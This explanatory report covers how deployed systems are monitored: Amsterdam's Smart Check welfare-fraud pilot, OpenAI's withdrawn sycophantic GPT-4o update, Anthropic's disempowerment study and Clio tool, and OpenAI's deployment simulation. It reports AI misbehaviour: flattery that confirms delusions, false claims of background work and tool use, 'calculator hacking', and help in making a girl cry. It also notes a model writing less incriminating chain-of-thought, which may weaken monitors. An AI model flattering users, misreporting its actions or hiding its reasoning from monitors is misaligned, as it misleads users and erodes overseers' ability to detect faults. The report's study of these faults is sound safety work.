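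The model probably flagged too many applicants because half of its training cases had deserved investigation, a far higher share than among real applicants, so a threshold of 0.56 was too low. This mismatch existed before launch, so it was not drift, and a higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The correction may have overshot when the model was used on ordinary applicants instead of people who had already come under suspicion, or part of the gap may have been chance.

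Accounts of the pilot conflict. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. It gives no figures, whereas Lighthouse worked from counts supplied by the city. The journalists' publications differ on whether a caseworker also reviewed each application or the model replaced that step. If the model replaced it, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, which makes the finding that it was no better than a human less certain.

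De Koning's team could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate, and asked for perhaps twelve more months. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city council endorsed his decision in April 2024.

### Outcomes known only for investigated people

Even a longer pilot would have left false negatives hidden. An investigation shows whether a flag was justified, but nobody investigates most of the people the model doesn't flag. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as pervasive. In the first section, the same problem hid the letting agency's false positives.

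How much the missing outcomes matter depends on the measure. The share of people flagged can be calculated without outcomes, so *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) leaves it out of its analysis as already solved. The city's false positive share and the false discovery rate require outcomes only for flagged people. The false positive rate also requires the number of unflagged people whose applications were in order. Lighthouse's figures count an unflagged application as in order if caseworkers agreed that it needed no investigation, so the figures depend partly on the judgement of caseworkers, whose own bias was in question. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy calculated only from observed outcomes may look better than it is.

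The direct remedy is to investigate a random sample of unflagged people. If 4 out of 100 randomly chosen unflagged applications contain serious errors, about 40 out of every 1,000 probably do. But this means searching the finances of people nobody suspects. Re-examining their paperwork without consequences is less intrusive but finds fewer errors. The city did this with flagged applications before the pilot. Neither method helps if investigators look harder at one group, because they will then find more errors in it.

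### When nobody has recorded the group

Amsterdam could test its model for bias by nationality because it knew applicants' nationalities. But nationality is only a rough guide to ethnic background. It doesn't distinguish a Dutch citizen born in Amsterdam to Surinamese parents from other Dutch citizens, and many victims of the childcare benefits scandal were migrants' children. European data protection law also restricts processing data on ethnic origin, although the EU AI Act has a limited exception for detecting bias, which a later section covers.

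Organisations sometimes use a stand-in for people's origins. The UWV, the Dutch agency for unemployment and disability benefits, sorted its fraud files by whether the surname looked Dutch. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the agency's board had the results for months before journalists published them. Joop's *Grove discriminatie bij UWV, cliënten vaker en zwaarder gestraft* quotes the newspaper AD's finding that, in one region, people with non-Dutch surnames accounted for 44% of the files and 74% of the fines. That works out at about 3.6 times as many fines per file as for people with Dutch surnames. The comparison does not show whether the cases were equally serious, and surnames can misclassify people who take a spouse's name or whose families have had Dutch names for generations. If such mistakes are random, they usually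 make a real gap look smaller.

Another approach needs no group labels. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) tests an "unsupervised" tool that searches the data for clusters of people whom an algorithm treats differently. Someone then has to find out who the people in a cluster are.

The law also limits who can check the model. Amsterdam could not give the journalists individual applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the journalists received only totals for eight demographic groupings. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that, to the newsroom's knowledge, this arrangement was the first of its kind. The journalists had to trust the city, which could have invented the numbers. Lighthouse saw no sign of that, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

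### How much a small pilot can show

Suppose a model wrongly flags 18 of 60 people in one group and 12 of 60 in another. That is 30% against 20%, a gap of 10 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error for a gap between two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, is

1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂].

Here the margin is about 15 points, so the interval runs from about −5 to +25. The data are consistent with a large bias against the first group or a small one against the second. With ten times as many people, 600 in each group, and the same percentages, the margin shrinks only to about a third of its size, or about 5 points. The interval then runs from 5 to 15, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

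Whether Amsterdam's 1,600 applications were enough to distinguish a real gap from chance depends on how often people were wrongly flagged. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Suppose there were 800 of each. If the rate for men was 10%, the rate for women was 12.2%, and the gap of 2.2 points could be chance because its margin of error is about 3.1 points. If the rate for men was 30%, the gap was 6.6 points with a margin of error of 4.6, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

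Unequal treatment is even harder to measure in smaller groups. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model corrected for migrants in general could still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain postcodes. Each subdivision leaves fewer applications to compare. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, as the Participation Council wrote, 1,600 applications would include about 48 fraudulent ones, too few to usefully compare how often the model misses fraud in different groups.

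According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city stopped because it could not rule out unintended discrimination "with certainty". No sample can provide that certainty, so a city can only show that a gap is probably smaller than a limit it has chosen in advance. If about 10% of applicants are wrongly flagged, measuring the gap to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 1,700 people in each of two groups. At the pilot's pace, de Koning's extra year might have supplied enough people to compare men and women, but not every combination that worried de Zwart.

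### What applicants could learn and contest

The city's public explanation of Smart Check was *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Algorithm Register, a national register of government algorithms. In the entry, the city lists the kinds of data used and promises that one employee would check a flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide. The city concluded that there was no automated decision-making. It also promises that the model makes clear which data led to a flag, but the training described in the entry is for staff. The entry doesn't mention any step at which applicants learn that they were flagged, or any way to object to a flag.

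The Dutch General Administrative Law Act lets an applicant object to a decision on a benefit, normally within six weeks, and then go to court. It generally allows no separate objection to a preparatory step such as a flag. A person whose application failed could therefore contest the refusal, but someone who was investigated and then received the benefit had no unfavourable decision to contest, even though the city's fairness measure counts that person as harmed. An article from the Max Planck Society states in passing that the pilot often gave applicants no clear reason and no effective way to contest the suspicion, but the article gets the pilot's end date wrong.

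The register is also an unreliable record of what happened. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (October 2026) reported that the register's entries are incomplete. Smart Check's entry has no start date. It marks the model as out of use but, as last edited in September 2025, still contains the claim that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do and selects applications better.

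### Did monitoring work, or should the city never have begun?

The project can be seen as a success because the city measured its caseworkers' errors as well as the model's, tested the model on live applications, found a problem and stopped before the model reached most applicants. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the Amsterdam project, is uneasy about how it ended because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but, by mid-2025, had postponed it several times.

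The Participation Council's members drew the opposite lesson. One member, Anke van der Vliet, said the risk of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" they had opposed the pilot. De Zwart considered the project "a bad idea" that no test could fix, because it judged people by patterns in other people's past behaviour. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, heard of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. She asked whether the money, an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte, would have been better spent on staff to talk to people. Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reports that Amnesty now wants governments to ban risk profiling. The Dutch group Algorithm Audit would allow it for welfare under strict conditions.

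The two sides are partly answering different questions. The pilot's monitoring measured, though imprecisely, whether this model was fair and accurate enough. Its results have little bearing on the council's argument about proportion, which would stand even if every group had the same error rate. The city had that argument in writing more than a year before the model processed its first live application, and responded mainly by changing the list of variables.

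## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: what user ratings showed and what they missed

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the chatbot had become excessively flattering. Researchers call this fault *sycophancy*, meaning that a chatbot agrees with users or praises them whether or not they are right. OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. In a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the chatbot had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

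OpenAI was both provider and deployer. Its users, about 500 million a week, were also the people affected, and unlike a sepsis patient or a welfare applicant, they could rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those ratings helped cause the fault and then made it look like an improvement, while users' written complaints helped expose it.

### How ratings entered the training

ChatGPT's default model at the time was GPT-4o. To update such a model, engineers first train it on good answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each source of scores is a *reward signal*. OpenAI combines several signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models, and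 whether users like it.

The result depends on how much each signal counts. Suppose a user shows the chatbot a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 6 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If quality makes up 90% of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.8 to 5.4. If quality makes up only 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.4 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery. (These numbers are invented. OpenAI has not published its own.)

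For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early, tentative assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is more definite. Based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, it reports that the company's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

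Sycophancy probably begins before models are trained on ratings, though. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training. After the models had learned from example answers, but before preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues did not test a reward built from a live product's ratings, so their results don't show that OpenAI's new signal was harmless. They do make it more likely that the signal strengthened a tendency GPT-4o already had.

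### Why the tests looked good

Before a release, OpenAI runs the new model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and other subjects. For the April update, these *offline evaluations* generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an *A/B test*, in which a company gives one group of users the old version and another the new one, then compares the results. If the company assigns users at random, the groups are otherwise alike, so a clear difference in the results comes from the update. But the test only covers what the company measures, and OpenAI measured ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

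OpenAI was therefore using ratings both to train the model and to test it. Training had rewarded the model for answers that earn a thumbs-up, so it was likely to earn more of them in the A/B test whether its answers had become better or only more flattering.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, a step it calls a "vibe check". Accounts differ on how clearly they warned of the problem. OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some were more concerned about tone and style and some had said the behaviour "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users in over-the-top language, and had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

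OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy. The company had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process, and the safety tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI released the model because its metrics were good, even though a few people were uneasy about it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

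The choice was harder at the time than it looks now, because a handful of testers may simply dislike a style that most users enjoy. But OpenAI could have tested their impression before the launch, for instance by giving both versions a few hundred bad business plans and counting how often each praised them.

### The weekend after the release

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI later conceded that it had not announced the update properly and that its release notes contained too little information about the changes.

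Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the plan had "potential". OpenAI's staff spent two days watching usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Such a change takes effect quickly because it doesn't require retraining the model. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

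OpenAI has not explained which evidence led it to roll back the update. The complaints probably mattered a lot, since the ratings in the A/B test had been favourable and OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up". Unlike a thumbs-down, they described the fault, and anyone could check them by giving ChatGPT a silly idea. Users were also comparing its responses in public, which helped because someone whose plan is called brilliant cannot tell whether the praise means anything until she learns that ChatGPT also praised bad ideas such as the cereal cafe.

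An earlier hint came in March, when Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The senders were delighted, so a system that measured only approval would have counted their emails as successes.

Complaints also miss problems. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was among "the last couple of" updates that Altman himself described as too sycophantic. The company kept that version because it did not want to lose the gains in mathematics, science and coding. The public outcry led OpenAI to remove the crudest flattery, but a milder form stayed in use for months. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital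 and three died. The count does not show how many of these crises a less flattering chatbot would have prevented.

Users who disliked the flattery could click thumbs-down, write custom instructions asking for blunter answers, or complain in public, but users who believed it had no reason to do so. In its two accounts, OpenAI does not mention contacting people who had taken advice from the withdrawn version.

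### What people approve of: the Claude study

The most detailed evidence on what such ratings reward comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that are not really their own. They call this *disempowerment potential*, since they could see a conversation but usually not what the person did afterwards.

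They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Clio, a privacy-preserving analysis tool. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another sorted the rest into four levels from "none" to "severe". The study and *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of it, give these rates for severe cases:

| Kind of potential | What happens in a severe case | How often |
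|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user, or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user relies on the chatbot for moral judgements across the board | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Reality distortion most often came from sycophancy, with the chatbot confirming what the user already believed, and less often from outright invention. At the observed rate of severe reality distortion, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate and severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those on software development.

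These rates are rough. The sorting model's ratings were within one level of human judges' ratings more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale because it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe".

Sharma and colleagues studied how users felt about such conversations using a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion, and this pattern held across topics.

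The team then looked at conversations with signs that harm had actually occurred. Approval was again above the baseline when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was far below the baseline when they had acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its moral judgement, often because they regretted doing so. Some had sent a message the chatbot drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me". Ratings can reveal harm that people recognise, but someone who has been talked into a delusion may rate the conversation highly.

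Sharma and colleagues are cautious about what the higher approval means. People who rate answers choose to do so and may differ from other users. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a less compliant answer. The approval may also reflect people's lasting wish to let someone else decide, in which case it would be sincere and not just a passing reaction.

Timing may also explain part of the gap. From June 2025 on, about 83% of all ratings were positive, and conversations with disempowerment potential were also more common in those months. This timing alone could raise the share of positive ratings for those conversations up to three percentage points above the baseline for the whole period, even if users did not prefer them.

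A further experiment tested a *preference model*, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer and supplies a reward signal in training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers invented 360 conversations in which a chatbot might easily take over, had Claude write 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the best. This did not much change the proportion of disempowering answers. The preference model did not appear to have the strong bias of the raw ratings, but it did not correct the problem either.

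It can be hard to separate answers that disempower users from answers that help them. In one example, an exhausted user who had not eaten by early afternoon asked the chatbot to "just decide for me". The preference model scored an answer that ordered the user to stop and eat much higher than one that gave the same advice but handed the decision back. The researchers labelled the first answer "supports disempowerment", but many people would find it the kinder of the two. If the rated conversations include many like this, some of the extra approval is deserved.

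### Should companies use ratings at all?

Suppose 1,000 people ask whether to leave a steady job for a risky business, and half get an encouraging answer and half a candid one. Twenty people in each half rate the answer. The encouraging answer gets 18 thumbs-up and the candid one gets 12, so their approval rates are 90% and 60%. The other 960 people gave no rating. The 40 who did rated the answer within minutes of reading it, long before the business could fail, and some of them were rating how pleasant it was to hear. A letting agency learns after some months whether its tenants paid, but a chatbot company may never learn what happened to the business. More ratings would not help in this example, because people would still give them before knowing how the business turned out.

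Experimental results differ on how much flattery people want. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes a study of 2,405 people that Stanford researchers published in *Science* in March 2026. After one conversation with a flattering chatbot about a personal conflict, people were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. People also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more eager to use it again.

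In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found, by contrast, that users slightly preferred a less sycophantic chatbot. They gave 1,500 people economic and social decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away, and let them consult either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. People rated the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

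These results are compatible because the Stanford team compared a flattering chatbot with one designed not to flatter, while Conlon and Schwardmann made an already sycophantic chatbot more so. People may enjoy some flattery but tire of a lot of it. That would explain the backlash against the April update, but not why users in OpenAI's A/B test preferred it.

There is still a good case for collecting ratings, because they take little effort to collect, come from real use, and cover subjects that no tester thought of. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and the ratings from regretful users in the Claude study support this. A company that ignored ratings would have to rely more on its own staff's taste.

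Treating user approval as the goal is dangerous. Ratings are safer as a way to choose which conversations to review, including some with the most enthusiastic ratings. If the company does use ratings as a reward signal, it also needs a test of honesty that does not depend on them. It could also ask users a week later whether the advice had helped. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, and Sharma and colleagues suggest training on long-term outcomes and having chatbots check in with users occasionally.

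### What OpenAI changed, and whether sycophancy has fallen

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish known limitations with each update. OpenAI itself was to judge whether it had kept these promises.

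GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend, so this time written complaints favoured a warmer model. OpenAI let users choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. HH had done very well on measures that included daily return.

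Evidence from 2026 does not show a general decline in sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and there has been no significant trend since 2024. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Губайловский, describes how Stanford researchers retested 50 known quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half the quirks had practically disappeared, but three had grown stronger, including sycophancy.

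A sycophantic chatbot does not always worsen people's judgement. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices after consulting the ordinary chatbot than people who had no chatbot. The chatbot favoured each person's side, but it also gave them information they had not considered. This benefit almost disappeared with the more sycophantic chatbot.

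## How AI companies search real conversations for faults

Besides ratings and complaints, a company that runs a chatbot has records of conversations, including those of people who were misled and never knew it. There are far too many for staff to read, so Anthropic and OpenAI have language models do most of the reading.

### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic's main tool for this is Clio, which its researchers used in the disempowerment study. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

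1. *Summarise.* A small model reads each conversation and answers a set question, such as what the user wants, leaving out private details. If Ruth Meyer of Lindau asks for help with her CV, the summary should say only that a user wants to improve a CV.
2. *Group.* Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, *k*-means, then groups the summaries whose numbers are close together.
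3. *Drop small groups.* Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. *Label.* A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. *Check.* Another model reads the descriptions, and Clio removes any group whose description contains private information.

Clio arranges the resulting groups, often thousands of them, under broader headings. Analysts see descriptions and counts but not the conversations. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

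Clio can reveal problems that nobody was looking for, because nobody has to list the topics in advance. Anthropic also uses *classifiers*, models that flag conversations for breaking its rules. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how worrying each conversation was, then looked for groups of conversations where its ratings differed from the classifiers' results. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how well their monsters fought. They had also missed many translations of sexually explicit text. A player whose harmless conversation was flagged could not have known that other players were being flagged too.

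Anthropic has also used Clio to make Claude refuse fewer harmless requests. Anthropic staff quoted on Willison's blog said they took only the topics from Clio and hired people to write new training examples on them. Other uses are more for research than for finding faults. For an index of AI's role in the economy, Anthropic sampled about a million conversations from one week, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025).

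Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is poor at finding rare events. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam this way, although no single conversation had broken the rules.

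### What Clio's tests measured

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about troubling subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it assigned 84% correctly. Staff also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate.

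A model checked the material from 5,000 real conversations for private information at each stage. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The model had correctly rated 98% of a separate set of test examples, so it could have missed a few cases.

These accuracy figures are for sorting conversations by topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that they do not apply when Clio is asked how Claude behaved or how users felt. If Claude is asked to name a problem in every conversation, it will do so even where there is none, and it may label a correct answer "overconfidence" because the answer contained no hedging. The resulting groups of conversations can suggest what might be going wrong, but Anthropic strongly advises against using them to measure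 how often a harm occurs.

### Looking for conversations that turn sour

OpenAI has tried a more direct way of finding faults that nobody had listed. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, searched past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse. The models then assessed whether ChatGPT had caused this, quoted the evidence and grouped similar faults.

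Conversations that turned sour were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT, without asking what the user meant, wrote code that deleted entire rows and made no backup. In another, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it cannot do, and the user waited for hours. In a third, it gave a user step-by-step help in making a girl cry. The girl could not have reported the conversation to OpenAI, because she was not part of it.

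Sheahan compared the models' judgements with those of human experts on a mix of real and staged conversations. GPT-5 matched the experts better than two older models did. The method also reproduced known differences between versions of ChatGPT. For example, it found GPT-5 less warm than GPT-4o, as users had complained.

Searching for conversations in which the user's mood worsens will probably miss users who are pleased with a harmful answer, as many were with the flattery in the April 2025 update. Users can also be unhappy when the chatbot is right. Oxford researchers found that people tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed, according to a summary Anthropic published in August 2026. So the model that reviews the conversation has to assess whether the user's annoyance was justified.

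### Ten false flags for every true one

Suppose a serious fault occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and a detector catches every case but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other conversations. In a million conversations, it would flag 100 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so only about 9% of its flags would be right.

The arithmetic is the same as for sepsis alerts, but the faults here are much rarer. A test set with a high share of faults can hide the problem. If half its conversations contained the fault, 99.9% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Sheahan's test set also had a higher share of faults than ordinary traffic, so good results on it do not show what share of flags would be correct in daily use.

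One remedy is to search where faults are more common. If this fault were twice as frequent in conversations that go badly, searching only those would produce about five false flags for each true one. Another is to have a person check the flagged conversations, which is feasible for 1,100 conversations but not for a million. A second model can check them for less money, but it may repeat the first one's mistakes. A company that counted unchecked flags would think the fault was eleven times as common as it is.

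### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Both methods described so far find faults after they have reached users. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for forecasting faults before release, called *deployment simulation*, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent conversations with an existing model, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next answer. Another model checked these answers for bad behaviour, and the share it flagged was the forecast. After release, the team ran the same check on real conversations with the new model.

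Replayed conversations look like normal use because they contain real requests. This reduces the risk that a model behaves well only because it detects a test. When the researchers used GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more of those from conventional tests.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. These included forbidden content, such as hate and help with violence, and forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4 as the number of flagged answers per 100,000.

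| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, but it also forecast that fabricated facts would halve, when in fact they became more common. Its largest error was on *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This was 21 times as common as forecast. Across all the releases studied, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

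OpenAI's existing safety tests use prompts chosen because they made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some type of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases, and the existing tests did so in 7.

A simpler method is to assume that each rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no more accurate on average. It was more accurate on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed most, but nobody knows before a release which behaviours those will be.

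The team registered its forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results. On 20 April, after the release, it replaced them with forecasts from an improved simulation, though it says nobody had yet looked at the results. The team later corrected two errors that had both made its method look better than it was.

### Where the forecasts can fail

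Most of the largest errors arose because the replay did not reproduce ChatGPT's working environment closely enough. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. Tools are the hardest part to copy, since a web search may return something different a month later, and letting an unreleased model change real files could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

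OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The researchers also replay only one answer per conversation, so the method may miss harm that builds up over many exchanges. However, replaying several answers did not noticeably improve the forecasts in their early trials.

The forecasts also depend on the model that checks the answers. It flagged only 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers for unsafe help with self-harm, so even 4 mistaken flags per 100,000 could account for the whole figure. The same model measured the rates before and after release, so it may have made the same mistakes both times, which would make a forecast look more accurate than it was. OpenAI tested these checking models earlier but acknowledges that they may be imperfect.

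To detect dishonesty, the checking model reads the *chain of thought*, the notes that a reasoning model writes before it answers. These notes may be becoming less revealing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, states that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating information. It also describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If those flags depended on the notes, the drop could be partly because misbehaviour had become harder to see.

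### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders cannot replay ChatGPT's private logs, but anyone can download WildChat, a set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations and compared the resulting rates of misbehavior with the real rates for three newer models. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat estimates correctly predicted which would misbehave less, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

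That is useful for a rough estimate, but the conversations are old and short, and about 3% of those replayed contain only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found errors about 37 times larger for six behaviours linked to tools and longer tasks than for the rest. Tool use and longer tasks have also grown the most since the data was collected. Outsiders usually cannot see the chain of thought, though on average its absence made the estimates only slightly worse.

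### Privacy and consent

OpenAI used conversations only from people whose settings allow it to improve its models with their data. It left out business customers and Temporary Chats, and automatically removed identifying details. Anthropic relies on a privacy policy that permits it to analyse aggregated, anonymised use, and it leaves business customers out of its published research. Some users who accepted such terms probably never imagined a model searching their conversations for signs of distress. The people users write about, such as the girl in OpenAI's example, were not asked for permission.

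Tamkin and colleagues accept that users may find Clio invasive. They argue that being open about the tool is better than building it in secret, and that Clio spares users from having employees read their conversations. They also consulted civil society groups and changed some of their plans in response.

It is disputed whether the protections are strong enough. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a copy of Clio on invented medical chats. They showed that a determined outsider who already knew a few facts about a person could sometimes learn that person's illness. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. It later gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from results it planned to publish, and they could not identify anyone.

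Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. Anthropic considers the stronger attack possible but far too difficult for what the attacker would gain. Annamalai and colleagues want a mathematical guarantee instead of a series of filters. Tamkin and colleagues had considered this and found such guarantees hard to apply to descriptions written in ordinary language.

### Who checks the companies?

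In most of this work, a company's own model judges the company's products, and its staff decide what to publish. Sheahan and Carroll warned that the OpenAI model they used to compare 15 models from four companies might be "marking its own homework". A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model. More broadly, OpenAI replies that forecasts can be compared with what happens after release. That is an advantage over a test with no later check, but the later figures come from private logs, so outsiders have to take them on trust.

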